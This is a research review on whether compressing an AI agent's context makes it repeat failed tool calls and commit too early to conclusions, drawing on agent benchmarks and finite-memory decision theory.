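Repetition should rise as the context budget shrinks, and most steeply when the budget is already small. In the corridor example, cutting the number of remembered failures from five to four adds 0.17 repeated tries, while cutting it from one to none adds 0.83. SMA* did no extra work until its memory fell to about a third of what A* used. An experiment that compares two large budgets may therefore find no difference, even if a much smaller budget would cause a lot of repetition. The effect also depends on how many things the agent has tried, because a budget with room for five failures is ample after three attempts but much too small after thirty.

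A memory limit should increase repeats of old failures the most. An agent that forgets its oldest failures first never repeats the most recent ones, as long as it has some memory. An agent that relies on summaries should mostly repeat failures from before the latest compaction, especially those the summary left out.

Short notes about failed attempts should sharply reduce repetition. One way to test this is to give two agents the same total context budget and reserve a small part of one agent's context for a list of failed attempts and the conditions of each. The agent with the list should repeat old failures much less often, and the benefit should grow as the budget shrinks. Measurements of repetition in agents with compressed contexts should also account for the resources each repeat uses. Reopening a short file may use fewer resources than keeping its contents in context, but rerunning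 a twenty-run timeout experiment almost never uses fewer than keeping its results.

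## Do AI agents repeat dead ends more when their context is compressed?

In most of the models that researchers have tested, they do. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, measured this on CodeGym, a benchmark of coding problems that an agent solves step by step by calling tools. They ran the same agents with their full history and with summaries, and counted loops. A loop is a tool call that has the same arguments as an earlier call in the run and returns exactly the same observation. If aₜ is the call at step t and oₜ is its result, step t is a loop when

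(aₜ, oₜ) = (aᵢ, oᵢ) for some earlier step i

Calls that differ only in spacing or in the order of their arguments count as the same call. An agent is not looping if it reruns a test after changing the code and gets a new result.

One agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked for the next unvisited server and got the location (3, 0). It then made the same request twice more without marking that server as visited, so it got the same location each time. It later marked the server and moved on.

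Looping and returning to a dead end are slightly different. An agent that looks up the same phone number twice is looping, even though the first lookup worked. If it raises a timeout to 30 seconds and later to 31, it may have returned to a dead end without looping. But exact repeats are easy to count, because a program can find them without judging whether an action was sensible.

### Loop rates with full history and with summaries

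Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 tasks with up to 30 turns each. When the history passed a set length, the harness kept the instructions and the six latest messages, and had the model summarise everything in between.

The agent looped at least once in 29.0% of runs with its full history. With summaries, that share rose to 51.0% at a threshold of 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048. The agent also solved fewer tasks with summaries, dropping from 31.7% with full history to 25.1% at 4,096 tokens and 20.0% at 2,048.

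The biggest increase came with the loosest budget, probably because of how the harness summarizes context. Each summary leaves only six messages word for word, whatever the budget, so a higher threshold makes summaries less frequent but doesn't keep more messages intact each time. If the agent forgot only its oldest failures, a budget that was slightly too small would be expected to do little harm.

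Exact repeats rose from 6.6% of actions to 24.8% at 4,096 tokens. Calls that repeated an earlier action but returned something new rose from 8.9% to 10.7%. Near-duplicates, such as the same tool with slightly different arguments, fell from 46.7% to 34.3%, perhaps partly because exact repeats took up more of the run. The study is therefore good evidence that summaries make agents repeat exact actions, but weaker evidence that they make agents return to the same idea in a new form.

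The table shows the percentage of runs that contained a loop for each model that Chen and colleagues tested both ways. The Qwen and Llama models summarised at 4,096 tokens and the Gemini models at 1,400. The Gemini rows include only tasks on which the agent needed a summary.

| Model | Full history | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0 | 38.5 |
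| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1 | 61.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, and the study doesn't explain why. It looped often even with its full history.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarised runs looped 1.9 times as often as full-history runs on the same tasks. This figure may be slightly too high, because a looping run gets longer and is therefore more likely to need a summary. The study's headline figure is a 2.9-fold increase, but it compares summarised runs on long tasks with full-history runs on all tasks, and long tasks produce more loops anyway. Over all 300 tasks, the rate rose from 21.3% to 34.3%, or 1.6-fold.

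With full history, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest loop rate of the three Gemini models, but its rate rose the most with summaries, so a stronger model is not necessarily less sensitive to compression. However, 1,400 tokens is about 1% of the 150,000 tokens at which Anthropic's software starts summarising by default, so newer models with normal budgets may loop much less.

### Deleting one record

A summary changes many things at once, so Chen and colleagues tested whether a missing record of a call can by itself cause an agent to repeat it. They took 300 points, from 253 tasks, where Qwen3-8B was about to act after a summary. They made two versions of each context, one with the latest completed call and its result and one without them, and sampled the agent's next action eight times from each. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was there and in 48.8% when it was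 missing.

The researchers chose these points before sampling any actions, so they did not select for cases where deletion mattered. In a second test, they varied the form of the record at 150 points where the agent had actually looped.

| Record of the earlier call | Samples that repeated it (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text | 15.3 |
| One-line statement of the call and its result | 17.6 |
| The same statement inside the summary | 16.5 |
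| The result, without the fact that the agent had made the call | 18.9 |
| No record | 43.3 |

One line worked almost as well as the original text. This suggests that summaries cause loops mainly by leaving calls out. However, summaries that explicitly listed past actions did little to reduce loops over whole runs.

With the full history in view, the agent was also more likely to repeat a call when another try was reasonable. Chen and colleagues compared looping points with 80 points where the same call had earlier returned different results. The agent repeated the call in 51.7% of samples at those 80 points and in 16.5% at looping points. However, the record's influence faded with time. Immediately after making a call that it would later repeat, the agent repeated it in 4.9% of samples.

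### The same state before and after a summary

Min and colleagues studied real summaries instead of single deletions. In paired AppWorld runs, they compared an agent's next five actions with and without a new summary, at 590 points and across 4,640 continuations.

Agents with the new summary made about 11 more errors per 100 continuations on their first action. For example, a wrong variable name in the summary can make code fail. Repeated calls rose by only about 3 per 100 on the first action, but they rose further on the second and stayed above the comparison group for all five actions. Plausibly, the agent first acts on a mistaken idea of where the task stands, then looks things up again.

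A separate test measured how much influence recent events keep after a summary absorbs them. Min and colleagues sampled 24 next actions from each version of a context and compared them with the agent's choices given its full history. Their measure was total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a under the two contexts, and the sum covers all actions. If an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 80% and 20% under one context and 60% and 40% under the other, the distance is 0.2. After a correction for sampling noise, the average distance from full-history behaviour was 0.149 when the agent had the older summary plus the recent events word for word, 0.233 when a new summary covered those events, and 0.289 when the events were missing. By this measure, the new summary kept about 40% of the original text's influence.

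Summaries also made agents worse at recognising that they had finished. At the last decision of each run, with a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with the summary, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% when the harness had only dropped the oldest text. An agent that misses the end of a task tends to keep working, so some of its repeated actions may be harmless extra checks and others may undo what it has achieved.

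Dropping old text did surprisingly well here for a method that keeps nothing from the early part of the run. At the same budget, it leaves more of the latest actions and results word for word and in order. That seems to help an agent keep track of where it is in the task, at least in AppWorld, where it can look up most of the facts it has lost.

The advantage is not consistent. The next table covers 168 other AppWorld tasks, which two models each attempted twice with a budget of 4,096 tokens. The summaries used a standard prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The last column shows the percentage of tasks that a model solved in one run but failed in the other.

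| Model | Context | Average success (%) | Solved only once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | Full history | 85.7 | 16.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Oldest text dropped | 63.7 | 21.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Summary | 71.4 | 23.8 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Full history | 82.7 | 17.9 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Oldest text dropped | 58.3 | 22.6 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Summary | 46.1 | 25.6 |

Summarising worked better than dropping the oldest text for MiniMax-M3 but worse for Kimi-K2.7-Code. On easy tasks, MiniMax-M3 solved slightly more with the oldest text dropped (92.1%) than with summaries (87.7%), but on hard tasks it solved only 33.3% that way, compared with 60.3% with summaries. A summary prompt that Min and colleagues tuned with their paired runs beat both methods on both models, so part of the problem lies in the instructions for writing summaries. On CodeGym, dropping the oldest text was clearly worse than summarising.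 With the oldest text dropped, Qwen3-8B looped in 65.3% of runs and solved only 18.0% of tasks.

The last column shows that compression makes agents less reliable as well as less successful. More tasks had mixed results under compression, whereas fewer would have if it had only put some tasks out of reach. So agents sometimes failed on some tasks they used to solve every time. A developer who tries a compressed agent once on each task could easily miss this.

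Min and colleagues can't tell how much of this damage comes from missing facts. The deletion test on CodeGym isolates the effect of a missing record, but only for one call at a time.

### A training run with broken summaries

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a large model at Tencent to work in a computer terminal, with rewards for passing each task's tests. In one training run, the summary length the harness requested accidentally did not match the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness then used a short fragment of the history instead.

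The agents repeated work they had already completed. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limits. Nothing crashed, so training continued to produce runs and rewards from agents that remembered very little of what they had done.

The growth from 22 turns to 30 could have other causes, since this was not a controlled experiment and the model was changing throughout. Yang and colleagues point out that longer runs can also mean that an agent is doing more useful work, or that the reward encourages repetition. They advise checking what an agent remembers after a summary before penalising long runs, because a penalty would not restore the missing history. The repeated work is better evidence of a memory failure than the number of turns, but they don't report how much work was repeated.

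### Repeating a call that is still in view

Missing records can't explain all the loops on CodeGym, because Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with nothing missing from its context. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the agent's context at each step of the summarised runs. In 25.2% of these runs, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, along with the result. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that a summary had replaced.

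The first figure is close to the full-history rate, so nearly all the additional loops involve summarised calls. A memory limit therefore explains the increase well, but explains almost none of the loops that occur even with the full history. The agent with summaries repeated a visible call in nearly as many runs as the full-history agent, even though it had fewer past calls in view. Its runs were longer, at 15.0 steps against 12.2, which gave it more chances to repeat one.

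A small chance of repetition at each step may be enough to produce these numbers. In the deletion test, the agent repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples even with the record present. If that chance were the same at every step, the probability of at least one repeat in 12 steps would be

1 − (1 − 0.033)¹² ≈ 33%

The calculation shows that an agent can use its records correctly about 97% of the time and still loop in a third of its runs. This is approximate, because the chance is not constant and the test covered only the latest call.

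The reason it ignores the record in the other cases is less clear, but it may be copying. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, and a record of a failed call contains the text of that call. *Feedback That Backfires* measures this in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the context included the call and its error message. On a logarithmic scale, 83% of the effect remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so most of it came from having the call in the context.

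This seems to contradict the deletion test, in which the record made a repeat much less likely. A follow-up by Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, offers a way to reconcile them. It tested eight small models on Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, and found that once a failed move was on record, its probability depended very little on how likely it had been before:

log p(after) ≈ constant + 0.18 × log p(before)

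A move that was 100 times as likely as another before the attempts would be only about 2.3 times as likely afterwards. The record therefore makes a model less likely to play the moves it was about to play and more likely to play moves it would never have played. The share of unlikely moves that a model would play as its first choice rose from none to 22%. It still repeated 38% of the moves it had been about to play.

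The original study created its failed calls by altering correct ones, so the models would rarely have chosen them. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had made itself. Both results could therefore be right. If so, a record of failed calls would usually help an agent avoid its own mistakes but still leave a substantial chance of repeating them. However, only four of Gumaan's eight models clearly showed the harmful effect, one showed the opposite, and all eight are tiny compared with the models that current agents use.

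Overconfidence is another possible cause. *TIDE* (2026) tested 17 models in five environments and measured how evenly each agent spread probability over possible actions. During loops, agents concentrated probability on very few actions, which the paper interprets as being confidently stuck. However, copying earlier text would produce the same pattern, because repeated text is easy to predict, so low uncertainty doesn't show why an agent settled on an action.

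*TIDE* uses a stricter definition, counting a loop only when the agent returns to an earlier state and immediately repeats the same cycle of actions. Qwen3-4B spent 32.0% of its actions this way in FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid without falling into holes. The larger Qwen3-30B looped slightly more, so size did not always help. The DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models spent at most 1.0% of their actions in loops in each of the five environments. These results are consistent with Gemini 3.1 Pro's loops on CodeGym, where a single repeated call is enough to count the whole run. Strong models may rarely get trapped but still repeat themselves occasionally.

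The same study also removed the agents' history entirely. In AlfWorld, a text simulation of household tasks where an agent has to remember where it has seen things, every model lost nearly all of its score. In FrozenLake, where the current observation shows the whole grid, seven of the 17 models did better without their history, though most of them improved only slightly. Losing the record of past actions should therefore matter much less when the agent can still see their results.

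An agent might also get stuck because its observations don't change. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied this with a simulated lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Whether one part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has 20 moves to free the target. With accurate reports of what each move did, GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, its success rate was about 2.85 times as high, or roughly 66%, and it repeated sequences of three or more moves less often.

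If a part doesn't move, an accurate report describes the same state as before, so the agent has little reason to do anything different. A false report changes the agent's context and may lead it to try something new. Trials of 20 moves don't need compression, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for these loops. Zenkri and Brock don't think noise improved the agent's reasoning. With only four parts to try, a little randomness may be enough for the agent to find the answer. Each noise level also had only 30 trials, and GPT-4o is an old model.

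The lockbox result fits a surprising finding in *Feedback That Backfires*. When the harness deleted a failed attempt and let the agent try again, exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, because the agent was back in the context that had produced the failed call. A summary that leaves out a failure may have a similar effect, since it removes the agent's reason to choose differently along with the text it might copy.

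### Do loops make runs fail?

Among runs with summaries, those with a loop failed more often than those without one in all six models for which Chen and colleagues report failure rates.

| Model | Failure with a loop (%) | Failure without a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4 | 12.8 |
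| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6 | 11.7 |

The gaps are large, but they could appear even if loops did no harm. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. An agent fails 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones, and it loops in 20% of the easy tasks and 70% of the hard ones. Suppose also that, among tasks of the same difficulty, looping doesn't change the chance of failure. Across all tasks, 67% of looping runs still fail, compared with 36% of the others, because most loops happen on hard tasks.

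Failure can also lead to loops. An agent stops once it finds the answer but otherwise continues until it runs out of turns, and late steps are much more likely to be repeats. In Qwen3-8B's summarised runs on CodeGym, loops made up 4.1% of the first five steps and 42.8% of steps 16 to 20. The correlation of −0.69 between loops and success in the lockbox study may partly reflect this too, since an agent that opens the box quickly has less time to repeat itself.

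A better test is to remove the loops and see whether success improves. Chen and colleagues tried a harness that refused to run a repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with an executed loop fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent still requested calls it had already made, which wasted its turns. Blocking repeats wasn't enough, but the test didn't examine what would happen if the agent had a better idea of what to do instead.

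They also trained agents to prefer the action that later ended a loop over the one that continued it. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell to 6.1%, and its success rate, 25.9%, again barely changed. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of its runs on those tasks, the same as the untrained agent, but took 2.7 steps instead of 13.0. Most of the untrained Qwen3-8B agent's extra steps seem to have been on tasks where they did not affect the outcome.

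Larger models gained more. The same kind of training raised success from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B, so both models recovered most of what they had lost to compression. Loops probably do cause some of these models' failures, perhaps because the models can solve the task if they don't run out of turns. But the training also rewarded particular alternatives to looping, so some of the improvement may come from choosing better actions in general.

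## Does a memory limit cause premature commitment?

An agent commits prematurely when it settles on an explanation or plan before using available evidence that would change it. In theory, a memory limit can produce this behaviour, because a decision-maker with very little memory does best by holding on to its conclusions. But AI agents also commit too early even when they have lost nothing from their context, so the memory limit can't be the only cause.

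Premature commitment covers two mistakes. Suppose the agent with the unreliable test sees one slow response and decides that the server is at fault. If it stops investigating other causes, it has settled too early. If it keeps blaming the server after reading a log that rules it out, it is revising too late. Collecting more evidence could correct the first mistake but not the second, because the agent ignores the evidence it collects.

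### The best use of three memory states

Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in the server or the database, and each log line independently points to the right one 60% of the time. Someone who counted the lines pointing to each would eventually be right almost every time. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) worked out the best accuracy anyone can achieve with only m memory states. In their model, each new state depends only on the current state and the latest signal, so the current state is the decision-maker's only record of the past.

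A simple counter with three states, "server", "unsure" and "database", moves one step towards whichever cause the latest line supports, or stays put if it is already at that end. If the server is at fault, in the long run the counter spends 47.4% of its time at "server", 31.6% at "unsure" and 21.1% at "database". A guess from "unsure" is right half the time, so the counter is wrong 36.8% of the time overall.

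The counter does better if it ignores most of the evidence against a conclusion it has reached. Let δ be the chance that it responds to a contrary line when it is at "server" or "database". Leung (2026), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, derives how long such a counter spends in each state, which gives

error = (1 + δr/2) / (1 + δr + r²), where r = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5

With δ at 1, this is the simple counter's 36.8%. With δ at 0.1, the error is 31.6%, and as δ approaches zero it falls towards 30.8%. No three-state rule can do better than that. For two equally likely hypotheses, Hellman and Cover's limit for m states is

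lowest error = 1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

Here γ measures how strongly signals can separate the hypotheses. A log line can favour either the server or the database by 1.5 to 1, so γ is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The table gives the long-run error (%) for three ways of treating the two end states.

| Memory states | Responds to every signal | Almost never leaves the ends | Never leaves the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
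| 3 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 16.5 | 30.8 |
| 7 | 20.0 | 8.1 | 22.9 |

Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, explains the pattern. The decision-maker has its best information in the two end states, so it should make as many of its guesses as possible there. But it has to leave them occasionally to be able to correct a mistake. If a three-state counter never leaves an end state, the first log line determines its answer. Even under the best rule, a counter at "server" is right only about 69% of the time. It stays at this fairly weak conclusion because three states can't record a stronger one.

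The counter leaves a state at random because it has no extra memory for counting contrary lines. Responding to a random 1% of them is a rough substitute for waiting until 100 have arrived. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proved that the memory saved this way has no upper limit. For any number of states m, there are problems where every non-random rule with m states is barely better than guessing, while a random rule with two states is almost always right.

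These are long-run figures, and the benefit of holding on takes a long time to appear. With δ at 1%, a counter that is wrongly at "server" needs about 280 more log lines on average to reach "database". Wilson's model represents the length of a run by the chance that each round is the last. For the three-state counter, it implies the following:

| Chance that each round is the last | Average number of signals | Best δ | Error (%) |
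|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 37% | 37.7 |
| 1% | 99 | 13% | 33.2 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 4% | 31.5 |

A decision-maker with little memory should therefore hold its conclusion more firmly the longer it expects to continue. With about ten log lines left to read, it should still respond to more than a third of the evidence against that conclusion.

The order of the evidence also matters, because someone who has reached an end state tends to stay there. Wilson describes two people, each with four memory states, who start on either side of the middle, one leaning towards hypothesis L and the other towards H. Both receive one signal for L and then two for H. The first person moves to the L end straight away and will probably ignore the next two signals. The second moves one step towards L and then two towards H, reaching the H end. The same evidence has pushed them further apart, although on balance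 it favours H. Over a very long sequence, the earliest signals lose their influence and the latest ones get too much weight.

The published version, *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), analyses the problem as a game in which a new player takes over each memory state in every round. This fairly describes an agent after compaction, which inherits a conclusion from an earlier context and may be unable to check the evidence for it.

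An agent could instead keep the latest evidence word for word, but this uses memory much less efficiently. Remembering the last three log lines takes eight memory states, since each line can point either way, and a majority vote among the three is wrong 35.2% of the time. The best eight-state rule can bring the error close to 5.5%. Leung notes that the gap can widen when signals come in many forms, because an exact record stores differences that don't affect the decision. This is a good theoretical reason for a summary to state a conclusion, even though the conclusion may then be hard to change.

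### Leaving out an explanation

A decision-maker with little memory and more than two hypotheses may do best to ignore one of them completely. Leung considers three equally likely causes and three memory states. Suppose each signal points to the right cause half the time and to each wrong cause a quarter of the time. A decision-maker who always believes the latest signal is right 50% of the time. One who ignores the third cause and uses all three states to choose between the other two can approach 80% accuracy when one of those two is the real cause, but is always wrong when the third is. Their overall accuracy can therefore be up to almost 53.3%.

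Of these two rules, the one that ignores a cause does better whenever signals are right less than 60% of the time. It excludes that cause from the start, whereas in the Minesweeper model of human planning, possibilities disappear at random when memory is full. An agent that followed this rule would never find the third cause, however much evidence it collected. Leung proves that leaving out a hypothesis is never the best policy when memory is large compared with the number of hypotheses.

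### Second thoughts about surprises

*Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints* (Jehiel and Steiner, 2019) models a thinker who can remember only one signal at a time. After each signal, the thinker chooses either to act on it or to forget it and draw another. In the paper's example, an investment gains 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one. The economy is good with probability 2/3, and signals are right 90% of the time.

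A thinker who gets a bad signal should sometimes look again. A second bad signal changes nothing, but a good one cancels out the first, which makes investing the better choice because the economy was probably good to begin with. Under the best policy, a thinker about to act is indifferent between acting and starting again.

Jehiel and Steiner's formulas imply that the thinker should act on every good signal and discard about 35% of bad ones. This bias towards the initial belief raises the share of correct decisions only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Dismissing surprises makes more sense when the evidence is weak. If signals are right only 60% of the time, the thinker should discard 92% of bad ones.

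The model also predicts that slower decisions are less accurate. In the investment example, decisions made after the first signal are right 91.2% of the time, and those made after the second are right 87.2% of the time. A thinker who has taken a second signal is more likely to be in a bad economy, where this policy makes more mistakes. Similarly, an agent that settles quickly may have an easy case, so a quick decision is poor evidence of premature commitment.

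### Depth before breadth

Considering only a few options can also make sense when the limit is on how much a planner can check. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe, 2021) models a planner who can examine a fixed number of places in a large decision tree and must choose them all in advance. Each place gives a reward of 1 with probability p, and otherwise a loss sized to make the average reward zero.

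Suppose the planner can make six checks and half of all places are good. Checking six possible first steps gives an average reward of 0.98. Checking two first steps and two continuations of each gives 1.36, because the planner can choose well twice. Both figures assume that the planner can always fall back on an unchecked place, worth zero on average. If only one place in ten is good, the two approaches give almost the same reward, 0.47 and 0.48.

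Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe find that a planner usually does best by checking just two options at each level and going deep. Checking more options per level is better only if good places are rare and the planner can make few checks, and even then the advantage is often very small.

This argument supports narrow plans better than narrow diagnoses. The rewards from each stage of a trip add up, but a bug usually has one main cause, and an agent that examines the wrong cause in depth may learn very little about the right one.

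### Early settling in failed runs

*OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks whose rules they had to discover. In one task, the agent has 200 steps to turn on a set of lights, and hidden logical links determine what each switch does. The best of more than 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025, solved 44% of these tasks, while people solved 82%. When the researchers revealed the rules, the strongest models succeeded almost every time, so discovering the rules was the hard part.

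The researchers read 47 of Gemini's failed runs and gave each at least one label. In 38 runs, the agent settled on a poor strategy without testing its hypotheses systematically. There were 27 runs with memory faults, 13 where the agent kept repeating invalid actions, and only 2 where it could not form a plan.

Of the 47 runs, 38 involved early settling and 27 involved a memory fault, so at least 18 involved both. But if the two were unrelated, about 22 runs would still involve both on average, so these counts don't show that one causes the other. At least 11 runs involved early settling without a memory fault.

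Most of these memory faults probably didn't involve lost evidence either. Xu and colleagues used the label when an agent had gathered the relevant information but failed to retrieve it or give it enough weight. The prompts kept every action and result but left out the agent's reasoning from earlier steps, so the agent had its evidence without its earlier conclusions, the reverse of Hellman and Cover's counter. A hypothesis the agent didn't test immediately could be lost at the next step, which may explain some of the poor exploration.

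### Looking for commitment inside a model

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of commitment in a model's internal activity. They had an agent using the 2024 model Llama 3.1 70B answer 100 questions ten times each. The questions required it to search for facts and combine them. At the fourth step, they measured how similar the model's internal activity was across the ten runs of each question. Runs tended to vary less in length on questions where the activity was more similar (r = −0.35). The association also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

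The runs had read the same text, which explains much of the association between the internal measure and the variation. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted the variation better than the internal measure did (r = −0.63), and the internal measure added nothing detectable once that overlap was accounted for. The association was also absent on the harder half of the questions (r = −0.02).

The measure doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, but this difference could be due to chance. The measure can therefore show that ten runs converged, but not whether any of them converged too soon. Telling the agent to commit to a strategy made its runs 28% less variable than adding an irrelevant instruction of the same length, but accuracy hardly changed (90.8%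 versus 90.2%).

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied when a model settles on a move within a single decision. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. Each prompt showed the whole grid and no earlier moves, so the model had no history to forget. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. At the median, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning.

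That isn't necessarily too early, because the preferred move had already changed six times on average, and the rest of the reasoning may have been a check on a good answer. Across all the interruptions, 76.7% of the preferred moves were among the best available.

More worryingly, these changes rarely followed corrections in what the model reported about the grid. At many points, Okcu and colleagues asked it six questions about the current state. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of the six answers changed with it only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

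The belief-action gap measures how much an agent loses by not acting on its own beliefs:

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

Both averages use the agent's estimated beliefs and values. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that the goal is upwards and 30% sure that it is downwards, and reaching the goal is worth 1. Moving up is then worth 0.7 and moving down 0.3, so an agent that moves down has a gap of 0.4. If it moved up and the goal turned out to be downwards, its gap would be zero.

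For gpt-oss-20b, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. Reasoning therefore brought the model's moves closer to its estimated beliefs, although those beliefs became less precise. The figures are rough because the researchers inferred beliefs from internal activity and values from past moves. After reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45% of moves.

The model's preferences were easy to change even when they looked settled. The researchers examined cases where the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%. When they added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, the model switched to that move in 62.5% of these cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. A summary that states a conclusion also adds a confident sentence to the context, so it might influence the next action more than the evidence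 justifies.

### Evidence that changes nothing

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They traced each failure to its earliest mistake, which came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on.

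The timing of the evidence helps to distinguish settling too early from failing to revise later. In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already available when the agent made the mistake. In the other 36, it arrived afterwards and the agent failed to change course. Agents retried or made a new plan in 34 of the 95 runs, but this never fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

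These figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample includes only failures. Suppose agents make an early mistake in 100 runs and later see evidence against it. In 80 of those runs, they use the evidence and succeed. The 20 failures would all contain unused evidence, even though the agents used it 80% of the time.

The labels are also uncertain because Claude, Anthropic's model, labelled the runs, and Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human readers. In 59% of the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs. Some failures also had an unrelated final cause. In 55% of the 29 runs from one system, the harness supplied an answer that no agent had written.

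### An attempt at repair

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRewind*, try to prevent premature commitment in agents that research a question on the web and write a report. Their software keeps a separate record of sources, claims, hypotheses and conclusions, including which ones depend on which. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, the software estimates the risk:

risk = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − T)

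κ is how much the conclusion narrows the set of hypotheses, λ is how much contrary information it would suppress, and γ is how hard it would be to undo. T is the estimated chance that later research would expose a mistake. If κ is 0.9 and λ and γ are both 0.6, their average is 0.7. With T at 0.7, the risk is 0.21, and with T at 0.2 it is 0.56. A threshold of 0.35 would accept the conclusion in the first case and block it in the second, because the agent would be less likely to discover its error.

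If new evidence contradicts an accepted conclusion strongly enough, the software withdraws the conclusion and everything that depended on it, except findings with independent support. This goes further than making a new plan while keeping the old belief.

With GPT-4o, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. When the agent started from the least plausible of five beliefs, that share fell from 46.4% to 20.2%. On average across four models and two benchmarks, the share of reference findings that the agents found rose by a modest 3.6 percentage points. On one benchmark, GPT-4o found 19.6% of them, up from 16.2%, so most of its omissions must have had other causes.

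The measure of premature commitment counts a conclusion as premature only if the agent later collects evidence against it. An agent that settles on an answer and stops looking may never find that evidence, and would then score well. Another test avoids this problem by planting claims in the early evidence. When that evidence was contradictory, the ordinary agent avoided adopting the planted claim without independent support in 38.2% of runs, while the agent using DeepRewind did so in 76.0%. DeepRewind adds both an organised record and a check on conclusions, so these overall results don't show how much of the benefit comes from better memory and how much from greater caution.

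### How much of this is memory?

Agents can commit prematurely or ignore evidence even when a context limit doesn't constrain them. Okcu and colleagues' model had no history to remember, and Mehta and Datta's agent kept its whole record in context. In 60 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents had the contrary evidence but didn't act on it.

These agents might still have had a memory problem, because a model can use only part of what is in its context. That could explain why they never mentioned some of the evidence. This explanation is less convincing for the grid task, where everything relevant fits in a short prompt.

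The finite-memory models are also a weaker argument about agents than they first appear, because three memory states are extremely few. With 21 states, which take less than five bits to store, the lowest possible error in the log example is 0.03%. An agent can fit a line such as "server 14, database 9" into almost any context, so a tight memory limit doesn't force it to hold on to a weak conclusion.

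A memory limit matters more when the agent can't reduce the evidence to a tally of support for each possible cause. It may not have thought of the right cause yet, or it may not see why a log line matters until it reads a later one. By then, it may have replaced the earlier line with a summary that attributes the problem to something else.

A smaller memory budget could make an agent more or less committed to its conclusions, depending on what compaction keeps. If a summary keeps a conclusion without the evidence for it, the agent can't see how weak the support was and may revise too late. An agent left with only the evidence may reopen questions it had already settled. Because these effects are opposite, they could cancel out in an average over many summaries.

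### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the context budget while keeping the evidence the same. An experimenter could do this by giving every agent the same bug and scripting the tool results, so that the same evidence arrives in the same order whatever the agent does. The first ten results might mostly point to the server as the cause, and the next twenty mostly to the database. Irrelevant output between them would trigger compaction at known points. Some agents would have budgets of 2,000, 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, and others would have the full history.

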